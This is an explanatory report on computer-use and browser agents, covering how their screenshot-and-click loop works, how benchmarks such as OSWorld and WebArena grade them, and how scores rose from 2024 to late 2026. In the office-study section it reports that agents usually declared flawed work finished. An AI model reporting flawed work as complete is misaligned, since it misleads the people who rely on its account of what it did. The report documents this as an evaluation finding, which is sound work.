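# Computer-use and browser agents: their progress since 2024 and their remaining brittleness

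## How computer-use agents work and how they are tested

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a computer's graphical interface, usually by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. A browser agent is a computer-use agent confined to a web browser. Both work through the same windows, buttons, menus and forms that people use, so they need no special connection to each program and can try to use anything a person can reach with a mouse and keyboard. People use these agents to search the web, fill in forms, manage files and move information between programs.

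Scores on standard benchmarks (sets of test tasks) rose steeply between 2024 and late 2026, yet agents still fail in ways that would be surprising in a competent person. Observers disagree about whether this record shows broad competence, shallow competence that relies on familiar patterns, or real ability that is not yet reliable. Part of the dispute is about measurement, so it matters what an agent does during a task and what counts as success on a benchmark.

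### From screenshot to click

The testing firm Artificial Analysis illustrates the routine with a tiny task in *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026). A spreadsheet lists May and June figures for paper, ink and tape. The May column has a total, 184, but the cell for the June total, C5, is empty. The agent is told to fill in that cell and save.

The agent starts from a screenshot of the Excel window. Its model, which accepts images as well as text, reads the three June figures (130, 52 and 18), adds them up to 200 and works out where C5 is in the image. It then outputs a request to click at (210, 237), which is 210 pixels from the left edge and 237 from the top. Its next request is to type 200 and press Enter. A new screenshot shows 200 in the cell and the word "Saved" beside the file name, since Excel for the web saves automatically; in a desktop program the agent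 would press Ctrl+S. The task is now complete, so the model calls a tool named "finish".

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model acts on a computer only through the developer's own program. The model writes requests, and the program carries them out, captures the result and sends it back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting anything. OpenAI describes the same arrangement for its GPT models, and warns developers that "completed" means only that the model has finished writing a request, and that the action, such as a click, still has to be carried out.

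A harness is the software around a model that supplies its observations, tools, memory and step limits. A published score depends on both the model and the harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports runs of Claude Sonnet 4 on the same 300 web tasks in two harnesses. The runs cost about $246 in one harness and $1,577 in the other, and the success rates also differed.

The harness enforces a step budget, the largest number of turns an agent may take on a task. Without one, a stuck agent could keep clicking indefinitely at its owner's expense. Budgets have grown as tasks have become longer. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the best-known test of desktop work, allowed 15 steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), a separate test from the same group with much longer tasks, allows up to 500.

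A model can also return several actions in one turn, such as clicking C5, typing 200, pressing Enter and taking a screenshot. This is called batching. Anthropic tells developers to run a batch in order, stop at the first failure and report which actions never ran. Batching saves time and round trips, but the model does not see the screen again until the next screenshot, so it can miss a pop-up or a slow page. Batching also complicates comparisons between budgets, because the same 500-turn limit allows very different amounts of work. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 482 actions in 103 turns per task with batching, and about 190 actions in 190 turns without it.

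### What an agent receives and what it can do

A screenshot is the input closest to what a person sees, and it works for any program that draws on a screen. But the model must then read every value and find every button from pixels alone.

On web pages, an agent can instead read the page's source code, which the browser holds as a tree of elements called the document object model, or DOM. The source gives the model exact text and labels, but also a lot of clutter that visitors never see. The accessibility tree is a trimmed version, which *VisualWebArena* (2024) defines as a structured, simplified representation of the page, optimised for assistive technologies such as the screen readers that blind people use. Each entry records an element's role, text and properties, so a search button might appear as `button "Search" [ref_4]`. The agent can then ask to click ref_4 without knowing where the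 button is on the screen.

Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a companion guide for work inside web pages, recommends such references wherever a page has a usable tree. They still work after layout shifts that would make a pixel coordinate wrong, and reading the tree often costs less than sending an image. However, they stop working when the page reloads or changes substantially. Some content is also missing from the tree. Excel for the web draws much of its interface on a canvas, which the browser treats as a single image, so an agent can read the grid in the supplies task only from a screenshot. On desktops, the problem is the tree's size. Xie and colleagues found that the raw accessibility tree of a full desktop runs to millions of tokens (the word fragments models use to process text), and they had to filter it heavily before a model could use it. Because neither the tree nor the screenshot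 is complete, many harnesses supply both.

An agent can operate any application by clicking at coordinates and pressing keys. Keystrokes need no aim, since Ctrl+S works wherever the Save icon is. Code is more powerful and comes in two forms. In one, the model writes a short program that moves the mouse and presses the keys. The agents that Xie and colleagues tested did this in Python, so one action could contain a loop that repeated a click down a column. OpenAI recommends writing code over issuing individual mouse and keyboard actions for its GPT-6 Astra model.

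In the second form, the program bypasses the interface by opening the spreadsheet file and writing 200 into C5 directly. Artificial Analysis found that leading models could do office tasks this way at a half to a third of the cost. Harnesses can also combine the two methods. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes one that lets its agent use both typed system commands and clicks to do the OSWorld 2.0 tasks.

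Every computer-use agent has to turn an intention, such as "press Save", into the right place on the screen. This is called grounding. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) count a failure as a grounding failure when the agent's intention was plausible but it picked the wrong coordinates or the wrong control. If an agent misreads 52 as 62 and types the wrong sum into the right cell, that is not a grounding failure, because it chose the right cell.

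Some grounding errors come from the harness. Models accept images only up to a certain size, so harnesses usually shrink the screenshot first. Suppose a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels becomes an image of 1280 by 720. The harness then has to multiply the coordinates of the model's click by 1.5, so that (210, 237) in the image becomes about (315, 355) on the real screen. If it skips that step, every click lands too far up and to the left. Shrinking also erases detail. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a very high-resolution display that is only about 5 pixels wide in the reduced image. It suggests remedies such as a zoom tool, larger buttons and the keyboard.

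Element references make the problem easier because the agent only has to choose from a list. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* website describes another approach, in which a general model plans the next action and a specialised model finds where to click.

### The loop as a decision process

Researchers usually write the loop down as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. In the version that Xie and colleagues give, the process has five parts, (S, O, A, T, R):

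- S is the set of possible states. A state is everything true of the computer at one moment, including files on the disk and windows hidden behind other windows.
- O is the set of observations: the instruction, plus whatever screenshot or accessibility tree the harness supplies.
- A is the set of actions, such as a click at given coordinates or a key press.
- T: S × A → S is the transition function. It takes a state and an action and gives the state that follows.
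- R: S × A → [0, 1] is the reward, a number from 0 (failure) to 1 (complete success).

At step t the computer is in state sₜ. The agent receives an observation oₜ and issues an action aₜ, and the computer moves to state sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). The process is "partially observable" because oₜ shows only some of sₜ. In the supplies task, the agent's screenshot shows the word "Saved" but not the stored file that the grader will open.

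An agent can rarely choose its next action from one screenshot alone, so it needs some record of earlier steps. In *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), each action depends on the instruction, the current observation, and all earlier observations and actions. This is written aₜ = π(I, o₁ … oₜ, a₁ … aₜ₋₁), where I is the instruction, o an observation, a an action, and π the agent's rule for choosing actions. In practice, the harness determines how much of this history the model receives. The first OSWorld agents received only the three most recent observations and actions.

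The loop ends when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or when the step budget runs out. In *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark then applies the reward function R to the final state, and an agent's score is its average reward over all tasks. This notation is a slight simplification, because the transition function T changes the state only when the agent acts, whereas a real screen may change while the model is still working out its next click.

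### Resetting the machine and checking the result

Two agents face the same task only if they start from the same state. OSWorld runs each task inside a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. It restores the machine from a stored snapshot, then runs a setup script that downloads the task's files, opens programs and arranges windows, so the agent often starts with work already in progress. The agent receives its instruction in ordinary language and runs until it stops or uses up its budget.

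The benchmark then marks the result, sometimes after a preparatory step such as saving an open file. A "getter" function fetches the relevant evidence from the machine, such as a modified spreadsheet or the browser's stored cookies, and an "evaluator" function tests it. For a task about deleting Amazon's cookies, the evaluator checks whether any remain. OSWorld has 134 different evaluators for its 369 tasks. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the correct response to those is to declare failure.

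Checking the final state has a clear advantage over comparing an agent's clicks with a recorded demonstration, which penalizes agents that complete the task with different steps. For example, an agent could put the June total into cell C5 by typing 200 or by entering a formula, and a check that C5 shows 200 accepts both.

The checks still depend on people writing them correctly. Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, using two language models as judges and human reviewers for most of the runs. They found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, but the checker rejected a valid result. In the other seven the task was broken; one OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery. Checkers can also pass runs that should fail, but the audit gives no estimate of how often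 because it covered only recorded failures. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route, where a checker that checked only the stops would also accept a driving route.

### Binary completion and partial score

Suppose an agent has to prepare and send a June expense report, and the benchmark applies ten checks of equal weight. Five cover the amounts in the report. The others cover the total, the file name, the attached receipts, the recipient of the email and the payment date given in the email. The agent gets everything right except the payment date.

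Binary completion is the share of tasks in which every check passes, so this task adds nothing to it. The partial score is the weighted share of checks passed, averaged over all tasks, including unfinished ones. This task contributes 0.9. If the benchmark's designers had given the payment date check 30% of the weight, it would contribute 0.7.

The two measures can give very different results. An agent that passed nine of ten checks on each of ten tasks would have a partial score of 90% and a binary completion rate of zero. An agent that completed nine of the tasks and passed no checks on the tenth would score 90% on both. More checks widen the gap. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of passing each check, it would pass all ten on about 35% of tasks, but all 27, roughly the average number in OSWorld 2.0, on only about 6%. Real checks are not independent, since one early mistake can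 cause several to fail, but additional checks still make full completion less likely.

Whether partial credit or binary completion matters more depends on the work. An expense report without a payment date may take ten seconds to correct, while a payment to the wrong account is worse than no payment. Partial credit can also be too generous. The grader in the supplies task checks that cell C5 shows 200 and that the other cells are unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would earn half the credit if the two checks counted equally. XLANG Lab audited its checks for this kind of problem and reports both measures, with binary completion as the primary one.

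### Simulated websites, live websites and full desktops

WebArena is the standard example of testing on simulated websites. Zhou and colleagues built working versions of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a store-management system, and filled them with data sampled from real sites. Because they control the sites, they can reset them to a fixed starting point and check the database to see whether an order exists. The sites also don't block the agent as a suspected robot or change unexpectedly. But rebuilding a modern website takes a lot of work, so the 812 tasks share a handful of sites, which limits their variety.

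Online-Mind2Web, introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), instead tests agents on the live web, with 300 tasks on 136 sites. Live sites change over time. Of 650 tasks the team sampled from an older collection, 47% no longer worked or had an outdated reference solution. Testers also cannot reset the sites or inspect their databases, so they have to judge success from what the agent did. The team used human annotators and also built an automatic judge, WebJudge, in which a language model lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded. WebJudge agrees with people about 85% of the time, so its verdicts introduce some error. The team left out sites with strong protection against bots, which makes the test somewhat easier than the web as a whole.

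OSWorld covers the full desktop. Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with an office suite, a browser, an email program, an image editor and other software, and 101 of them involve more than one application. According to the research group Epoch AI, about a tenth of the tasks rely on live data from the internet, so their difficulty can change even if nobody edits the benchmark. XLANG Lab fixed more than 300 problems, including changed web pages, for OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of July 2025. For OSWorld 2.0, the lab used WebArena's solution and hosted 31 websites of its own, including an email service, a bank and a visa application portal.

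## Scores from 2024 to late 2026

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues released WebArena, a test of agents on simulated websites. Their best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, completed about 14% of the tasks, and people completed about 78%. In April 2024, Xie and colleagues released OSWorld, which tests agents on a full desktop. The best model they tested completed 12.24% of the tasks, and people completed 72.36%. Developers have since reported much of their progress on OSWorld and its successors, so the later scores in this section come from those tests.

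### The human figure

Later announcements often compare an agent's score with the human score of 72.36%, which came from computer-science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks before and did not know the programs. A typical task took them about two minutes. Their score is not a ceiling on human performance, since someone who edits images for a living would presumably beat a student opening the image editor for the first time.

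Some of the students' failures may also have come from flaws in the test. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a task that asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. A person could reasonably change the spacing of the empty line between the paragraphs or leave it alone, and the lab concluded that the check should accept both. The lab repaired problems like this one in July 2025 but kept the human figure of about 72% from the original study, so agents' scores on the repaired test are compared with a human score from the unrepaired one.

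An agent that scores 73% may still fail tasks that the students found easy, because some of the tasks it passes may be ones that they failed.

### The first commercial agents

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. LLM Stats' pages of published results list the model at 14.9% on *OSWorld Screenshot-only* and 22.0% on *OSWorld Extended*, the latter from a run that allowed it more steps. This 7.1-point difference is more than twice the gap between the lower score and the best result from six months earlier.

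OpenAI announced a score of 38.1%, with a large step budget, for the model behind Operator, the browser agent it launched in January 2025. Steel.dev, a browser-infrastructure company, lists another OpenAI figure, 32.6% at 50 steps. XLANG Lab tested the model on the repaired benchmark in July 2025 and got 31.3% at 50 steps and 30.5% at 100. Yutori, which builds its own agent, reproduces those two results from the lab's official workbook in its *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). All four scores can be correct, because the step budgets and benchmark versions differ.

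### What the July 2025 repair changed

By mid-2025, 15 months after OSWorld's release, its scores had become hard to compare. About ten people at XLANG Lab spent roughly two months working through around 300 complaints about the benchmark. Some came from companies whose agents were scored on it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI.

Many of the faults came from the live web. One task required a file export that speedtest.net had since removed, and other sites had started to block automated visitors. The lab moved some tasks to equivalent sites and rewrote checks that depended on a page's internal structure. Other faults came from timing. One setup script pressed the down arrow eight times to place the cursor on the ninth line of a document. If the word processor was still loading, the cursor ended up somewhere else and the agent started from the wrong state.

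The instructions and checks had problems too. "Fill all blank cells" did not specify which part of the spreadsheet to fill. Agents also found unforeseen ways to do some tasks that the lab had marked as impossible, such as changing the background of a code editor by installing an extension. In the repaired version, spreadsheet checks ignore harmless formatting such as a dollar sign, and visual checks tolerate small differences in colour.

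The lab changed the checks but left the tasks' wording alone wherever it could, to keep scores roughly continuous with earlier ones. Although the new checks are more tolerant, Operator's model scored slightly lower at 50 steps than it had earlier with the same limit, so no fixed correction converts old scores to new ones.

Before the repair, developers ran OSWorld on their own machines, and according to the lab, some people modified tasks to score higher. The lab moved the benchmark to cloud servers, where 50 copies can run at once and a full test takes minutes instead of more than ten hours. It also offered to run submitted agents itself or to inspect logs from institutions it trusts, and it lists those results as verified. Developers still publish their own figures as well.

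CoACT-1, a system from Salesforce and two universities, led the early verified results with 60.76%, already far above Operator's score. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest among the general-purpose models, at 43.9%. Raising the step budget from 15 to 100 increased the score of OpenAI's o3 from 9.1% to 23.0%.

### Passing the human figure

Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Yutori lists the lab's own result as 62.9% at 100 steps, which is close to that figure. The same model scored 42.9% at 15 steps.

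The next two records depended on repeated attempts. In October 2025, Simular's Agent S3 reached 69.9% with OpenAI's GPT-5 by attempting each task ten times and choosing the best attempt. With a single attempt, it averaged 62.6%. In December, a version that combined Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5 reached 72.6% by the same method. It was the first verified entry to exceed the human figure, by about a quarter of a percentage point, or one task out of 369. With one attempt per task, Agent S3 with Opus 4.5 scored 66.0%.

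The date on which agents outscored people therefore depends on which results one counts. Lenovo's HIPPO Agent, built on Opus 4.5, was the first verified system to do so with a single attempt per task, scoring 74.5% in late February 2026. On 5 March OpenAI released GPT-5.4 with a score of 75%, and Future Humanism (2026) called it the first general-purpose model above the human level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell just short in a verified test three days later, at 72.1%. In April two models passed the human score in verified tests without using code or an accessibility tree: Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 (73.1%) and H Company's Holo3 (80.4%). These dates deserve little weight because of how the human score was obtained.

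By June 2026, developers had reported scores of 78.7% for GPT-5.5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 in their launch documents (R&D World, 2026). The verified score for Fable 5, dated 1 August, is 86.0%. Steel.dev lists Alibaba's own figure of 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max.

The top verified entry, at 90.2%, is from Intelligence Indeed, a company in China's Zhejiang province. The workbook dates it to 25 July. In August, 赵 (2026) reported in *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* that no Chinese team had led the list before. The entry is a framework that can run code as well as click, whereas Fable 5 could use only the graphical interface, so the four-point gap between them does not measure a difference between two models.

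The main results on WebArena and the first two versions of OSWorld are these:

| Date | System | Benchmark version | Who ran or verified the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 agent | WebArena | The benchmark's authors | about 14% |
| 2023 | People | WebArena | The benchmark's authors | about 78% |
| April 2024 | Best model tested | OSWorld | The benchmark's authors | 12.24% |
| April 2024 | People | OSWorld | The benchmark's authors | 72.36% |
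| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots only | OSWorld | Anthropic | 14.9% |
| January 2025 | Operator's model | OSWorld | OpenAI | 38.1% |
| July 2025 | Operator's model, 50 steps | OSWorld-Verified | XLANG Lab | 31.3% |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | OSWorld-Verified | XLANG Lab | 60.8% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld-Verified | Anthropic | 61.4% |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5, best of ten | OSWorld-Verified | XLANG Lab | 69.9% |
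| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, best of ten | OSWorld-Verified | XLANG Lab | 72.6% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OSWorld-Verified | OpenAI | 75% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld-Verified | Anthropic | 83.4% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed Agent | OSWorld-Verified | XLANG Lab | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | OSWorld-Verified | XLANG Lab | 86.0% |

Small score differences among the top systems mean little. Most verified entries come from a single run, so the workbook's standard deviation of 0.0 for them does not measure variation between runs. Where the lab lists several runs of a leading system, the standard deviation is one to two points, or slightly more.

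Scores on the benchmark are also nearing the maximum, as they are for office work in a browser, where top models reach 98% in tests by Artificial Analysis. A score of 90.2% leaves about 36 of the 369 tasks, and the test is probably at fault for some of those failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports an audit in which 15.3% of failures were wrong verdicts. That share should grow as agents improve, because they will make fewer real errors while the broken checks remain. The benchmark can also miss differences between models. Claude Opus 5's verified score on OSWorld-Verified is 83.4%, exactly what Anthropic had reported for Opus 4.8, though Opus 5 is clearly stronger on longer tasks.

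### OSWorld 2.0

Those longer tasks come from OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Scores fell sharply on the new benchmark. The best agent in the lab's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8 with batched actions, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned a partial score of 54.8%.

Partial score and binary completion don't always rank agents the same way. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard hosted by the data company Snorkel AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score rises from 33.9% at medium reasoning effort to 41.5% at maximum effort, while its binary completion falls from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task. Among those who republish the results, Epoch AI charts binary completion, while Steel.dev ranks by partial score because it separates the systems better.

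The step budget can also change how models compare. At 150 steps, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a partial score of 46.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 a partial score of 20.3%. At 500 steps their scores are nearly equal, at 49.5% for GPT-5.5 and 49.1% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 could batch its actions in these runs and Opus 4.7 could not, so GPT-5.5 could do more in each step.

Later results are harder to compare, because there is no longer one OSWorld 2.0. A release of 8 August changed tasks and grading. Some developers use only the offline set, the tasks that work without internet access, and Anthropic changed tasks and grading again for its test of Claude Fable 5.1. The main results, with a dash where the source gives no binary figure:

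| Date | System | Version or subset | Who ran the test | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 2.0, full set | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5, batched | 2.0, full set | XLANG Lab | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | Anthropic | – | 70.6% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | Snorkel AI | 31.43% | 68.31% |
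| By September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, August release, modified tasks and grading | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| By September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2.0, August release, offline set | OpenAI | – | 72.6% |
| Autumn 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.0, August release, offline set | Google | – | 69.2% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline set | Anthropic | – | 89.3% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.1, offline set | Listed by Anthropic | – | 81.5% |
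| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline set | Listed by Anthropic | – | 79.5% |

Opus 5 is the best example of how much the test setup matters, because several groups have tested it. Steel.dev records that Anthropic's score of 70.6% is an average over five runs, with Opus 4.8 grading the minority of checks that need a model's judgment. XLANG Lab got 70.2% on the offline set, and Snorkel AI got 68.31% in an independent run. The three scores agree to within about two points.

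But Snorkel AI's leaderboard also has Opus 5 in first place, with 44.33% binary completion and a partial score of 77.67%, at the same reasoning effort and also with batching. Snorkel AI doesn't explain the difference. Neither 44.33% nor 31.43% corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 108, perhaps because some runs left tasks out or the figures are averages. Until someone explains the higher pair of scores, the lower pair is safer to cite, because Steel.dev identifies who ran the test and under what step budget.

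The 41.7% for Fable 5.1 needs similar care. It is twice Opus 4.8's score in June, but Anthropic's changes to the tasks and grading could account for some of the gain. OpenAI evidently thought the figure unsuitable for comparison. In its model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, it left the OSWorld 2.0 entry for Fable 5.1 blank and explained in a footnote that the Claude scores it did list came from the official settings.

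OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra comes from the offline set and is the highest score at any level of reasoning effort. Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three runs, which gives a slightly higher score than an average of five would. The choice of subset can also affect scores. GPT-5.6 Sol has a partial score of 65.7% on the offline set in OpenAI's tests, and about 63% in Snorkel AI's and OpenAI's other runs.

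The newest scores use another version of the benchmark, OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and reported that it scored 89.3% on the offline set, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.2% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 81.5% (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra is missing from that comparison and from Snorkel AI's OSWorld 2.0 list, but it leads Snorkel AI's table for Agents' Last Exam, a separate test of long professional tasks, with 47.5% against 46.9% for Fable 5.2.

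### A false trend

OpenAI's announcement lists GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, and Anthropic's November table lists it at 79.5% on OSWorld 2.1. Both are partial scores on an offline set. A chart that combined the two versions would misleadingly show a gain of almost seven points in about two months, even though the model is the same.

Comparing scores from different benchmark versions also makes real progress look larger than it was. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on Anthropic's modified version of 2.0, and Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on 2.1, a difference of 11.4 percentage points. Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 at 83.5% on 2.1, so the gain on that version is 5.8 points.

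Six points is still a substantial gain between successive models, and other comparisons within a single table also show improvement on long tasks, at least in partial scores. OpenAI's table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 65.7% and GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%. Anthropic's table for Opus 5, as reproduced by Steel.dev, lists Opus 4.8 at 55.7% and Opus 5 at 70.6%.

It is much less clear how many whole workflows the newest agents finish, because Anthropic's November table has no binary completion figures. Fable 5.2's partial score of 89.3% is an upper limit on its binary completion rate, since a finished task counts fully towards both measures. The true rate could be far lower, as the two measures were 36 points apart for Fable 5.1 on the modified tasks.

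## The case that the gains show broad competence

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as "the world's best computer use model". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a press briefing that day that the model could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed", according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026). He also thought it reasonable to call Astra the first model of the "AGI era", though researchers disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI).

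Some people outside the AI companies hold a similar view of computer use. Three days after the launch, Furze (2026) wrote in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that the problem was solved "for the most part". Furze, an author and consultant, based this on regularly using Claude in a web browser to manage a website, update course materials and handle business administration. Furze doesn't think the new models amount to AGI. In December, Artificial Analysis announced that AI agents had solved browser-based office work.

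These optimists argue that general models can now operate many kinds of software, that agents beat hard tests within months, and that they have become faster as well as more accurate. Many of them have a financial interest in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from the agents they praise, and Forlini described the video that OpenAI showed reporters as seamless but staged. Furze sells courses on AI. Artificial Analysis doesn't make the models it tests, so its study deserves more weight than a launch announcement.

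### One model for many programs

Companies have usually linked AI models to their software through connectors, pieces of code each written for one program. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, it pointed out that almost every organisation has software it can't easily automate, including old systems that can't receive commands from other programs. A model that uses the screen needs no connector. Brockman made the same argument at the Astra launch, saying that software already has an interface designed for a general intelligence, the human user (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). He also said that OpenAI's researchers had discussed an agent that works from pixels with a keyboard and mouse in the company's earliest days.

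The argument depends on skills carrying over from one program to another. Anthropic reported an early sign of this in October 2024. It had trained Claude to use a computer on just a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and was surprised by how quickly the model generalised. But the model released that month scored only 14.9% on OSWorld from screenshots, so the skills that carried over at first were fairly basic.

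The range of tasks is much wider now. The demonstrations OpenAI published with Astra include a circuit board, a car transmission, a US tax return, a formatted legal document and an appointment at a vehicle-licensing office. They show that the model can do each task at least once, but a seller picks its best examples, and a demonstration doesn't show how often the same request would fail.

Benchmark results are better evidence. XLANG Lab's list of verified OSWorld results, which Yutori reproduces, marks each model as general or specialised. In August 2026, the general models Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 held the top three places among models that used only the graphical interface. However, Muse Spark's 80.7% was only slightly above the 80.4% that the specialised model Holo3 had scored in April, and that gap is far smaller than the variation between Holo3's own runs.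 "Specialised" here means built for operating interfaces rather than for one application, so Holo3 also had to work across all of OSWorld's programs. The list therefore supports the claim that one model can handle many programs, but it doesn't show that general training is clearly better than specialised training.

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested breadth at a finer level, with 2,910 short tasks built around 97 kinds of control found on modern web pages, such as date pickers and filterable tables. Working from screenshots alone, the general model GPT-5.4 passed 83.8% of the tasks, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model trained for graphical interfaces, passed 12.6%. UI-TARS is a small model and ran in its own harness, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of general training. GPT-5.4's score is more informative, since a model that knew only a handful of common controls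 could not have passed so many tasks. However, the average pass rate across the tested agents was below 60% on sliders, drag-and-drop lists and splitters (the bars that resize two neighbouring panes), which people finish in a step or two.

Newer models are also better at finding the right place to click, a skill called grounding. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of this skill, OpenAI reports 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model.

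### The office study

The strongest independent evidence for the optimists comes from Artificial Analysis, which wrote 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. In each task, the model received a short brief and some input files to edit and save in a real OneDrive folder. It worked only from screenshots, without an accessibility tree, extracted document text or direct access to the files.

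The harness offered 17 tools. Fifteen operated the browser, for example by clicking, scrolling, sending keystrokes or switching tabs. Another ran several browser actions in one batch, and the last ended the task. Each task had a two-hour time limit, and most allowed 120 turns, plus 50 if the model had to deliver a second file. A grader then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit. It used no AI model, and the same file always got the same marks.

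GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Two tasks that require the model to follow a drawn line, Memorial Cards and Music Charts, account for all the points Opus 5.5 lost, more than 90% of those Astra lost, and more than 80% of those Terra and Sol lost. On the other 50 tasks Opus 5.5 scored 100%, Astra 99.9%, Terra 99.6% and Sol 99.5%.

Opus 5.5 completed at least 50 of the 52 tasks, or 96%, because it scored 100% on 50 of them, which requires passing every check. The completion rate matters because the 98% is a partial score, and on OSWorld 2.0 agents have earned high partial scores while finishing few tasks.

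Artificial Analysis also found that five models (Terra, Opus 5.5, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving, and that most of the points models lost came from misreading the screen. By contrast, *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) attributed 23% of the errors of GTA1, then a leading open-source agent, to poor grounding. The two studies used different tasks, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly, but a fall from about a quarter of errors to none is hard to explain by the choice of tasks alone.

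The firm had meant to publish a benchmark, but the leading models all scored 98%, which made it of little use for ranking them. It tried to make the tasks harder by toughening them until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and enlarging the parts where agents had gone wrong. None of this produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use, so the firm published its findings instead. In some ways this failure is more impressive than the 98% scores, because the firm was actively looking for the models' limits, while a high score can come from an easy test.

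Some of the findings are unfavourable. The agents usually reported flawed work as finished, several models repeated some of their mistakes on every attempt, and the top models did slightly better when they could write code instead of using the browser.

### Hard tests overtaken within months

Agents took about 20 months to reach the human score on the original OSWorld. On OSWorld 2.0, the best partial score rose from 54.8% to 77.9% in about three months, although Anthropic's changes to the test may account for part of that gain.

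Scores are rising so fast that arguments based on a current score can quickly become outdated. In July, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) cited the best completion rate on OSWorld 2.0, 20.6%, as evidence that agents were not ready for real work. A few months later, Steel.dev listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 32.0% on the August release of the benchmark. By then, a July conclusion that four out of five such workflows were beyond agents' abilities would have been wrong.

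But agents still fail to finish most OSWorld 2.0 tasks, and finishing matters most to someone who wants a job done. Muse Spark 1.3 left more than two thirds of the tasks unfinished. Sai, an agent from Simular, which helped create the benchmark, earned a partial score of 73.0% by Simular's own account and completed 28.25% of the tasks. Completion rates have risen so far, so optimists can reasonably expect them to keep rising. That is a forecast, though, and the office study is not evidence for it because its main tasks are much shorter.

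### Gains in speed

In 2025 agents were very slow. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person with basic computer skills less than 30 seconds. They timed two leading open-source agents on 39 OSWorld tasks and found that the agents spent most of the time waiting for large models to plan the next step and to check or compare plans, and hardly any of it clicking and typing. Each call to a model also included a record of all the earlier steps, so the calls became slower as the task went on. Even the best of 16 agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as a task required.

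An agent can therefore become faster if the model thinks more briefly, chooses a more direct route or returns several actions in one turn, or if the harness adds less delay between turns.

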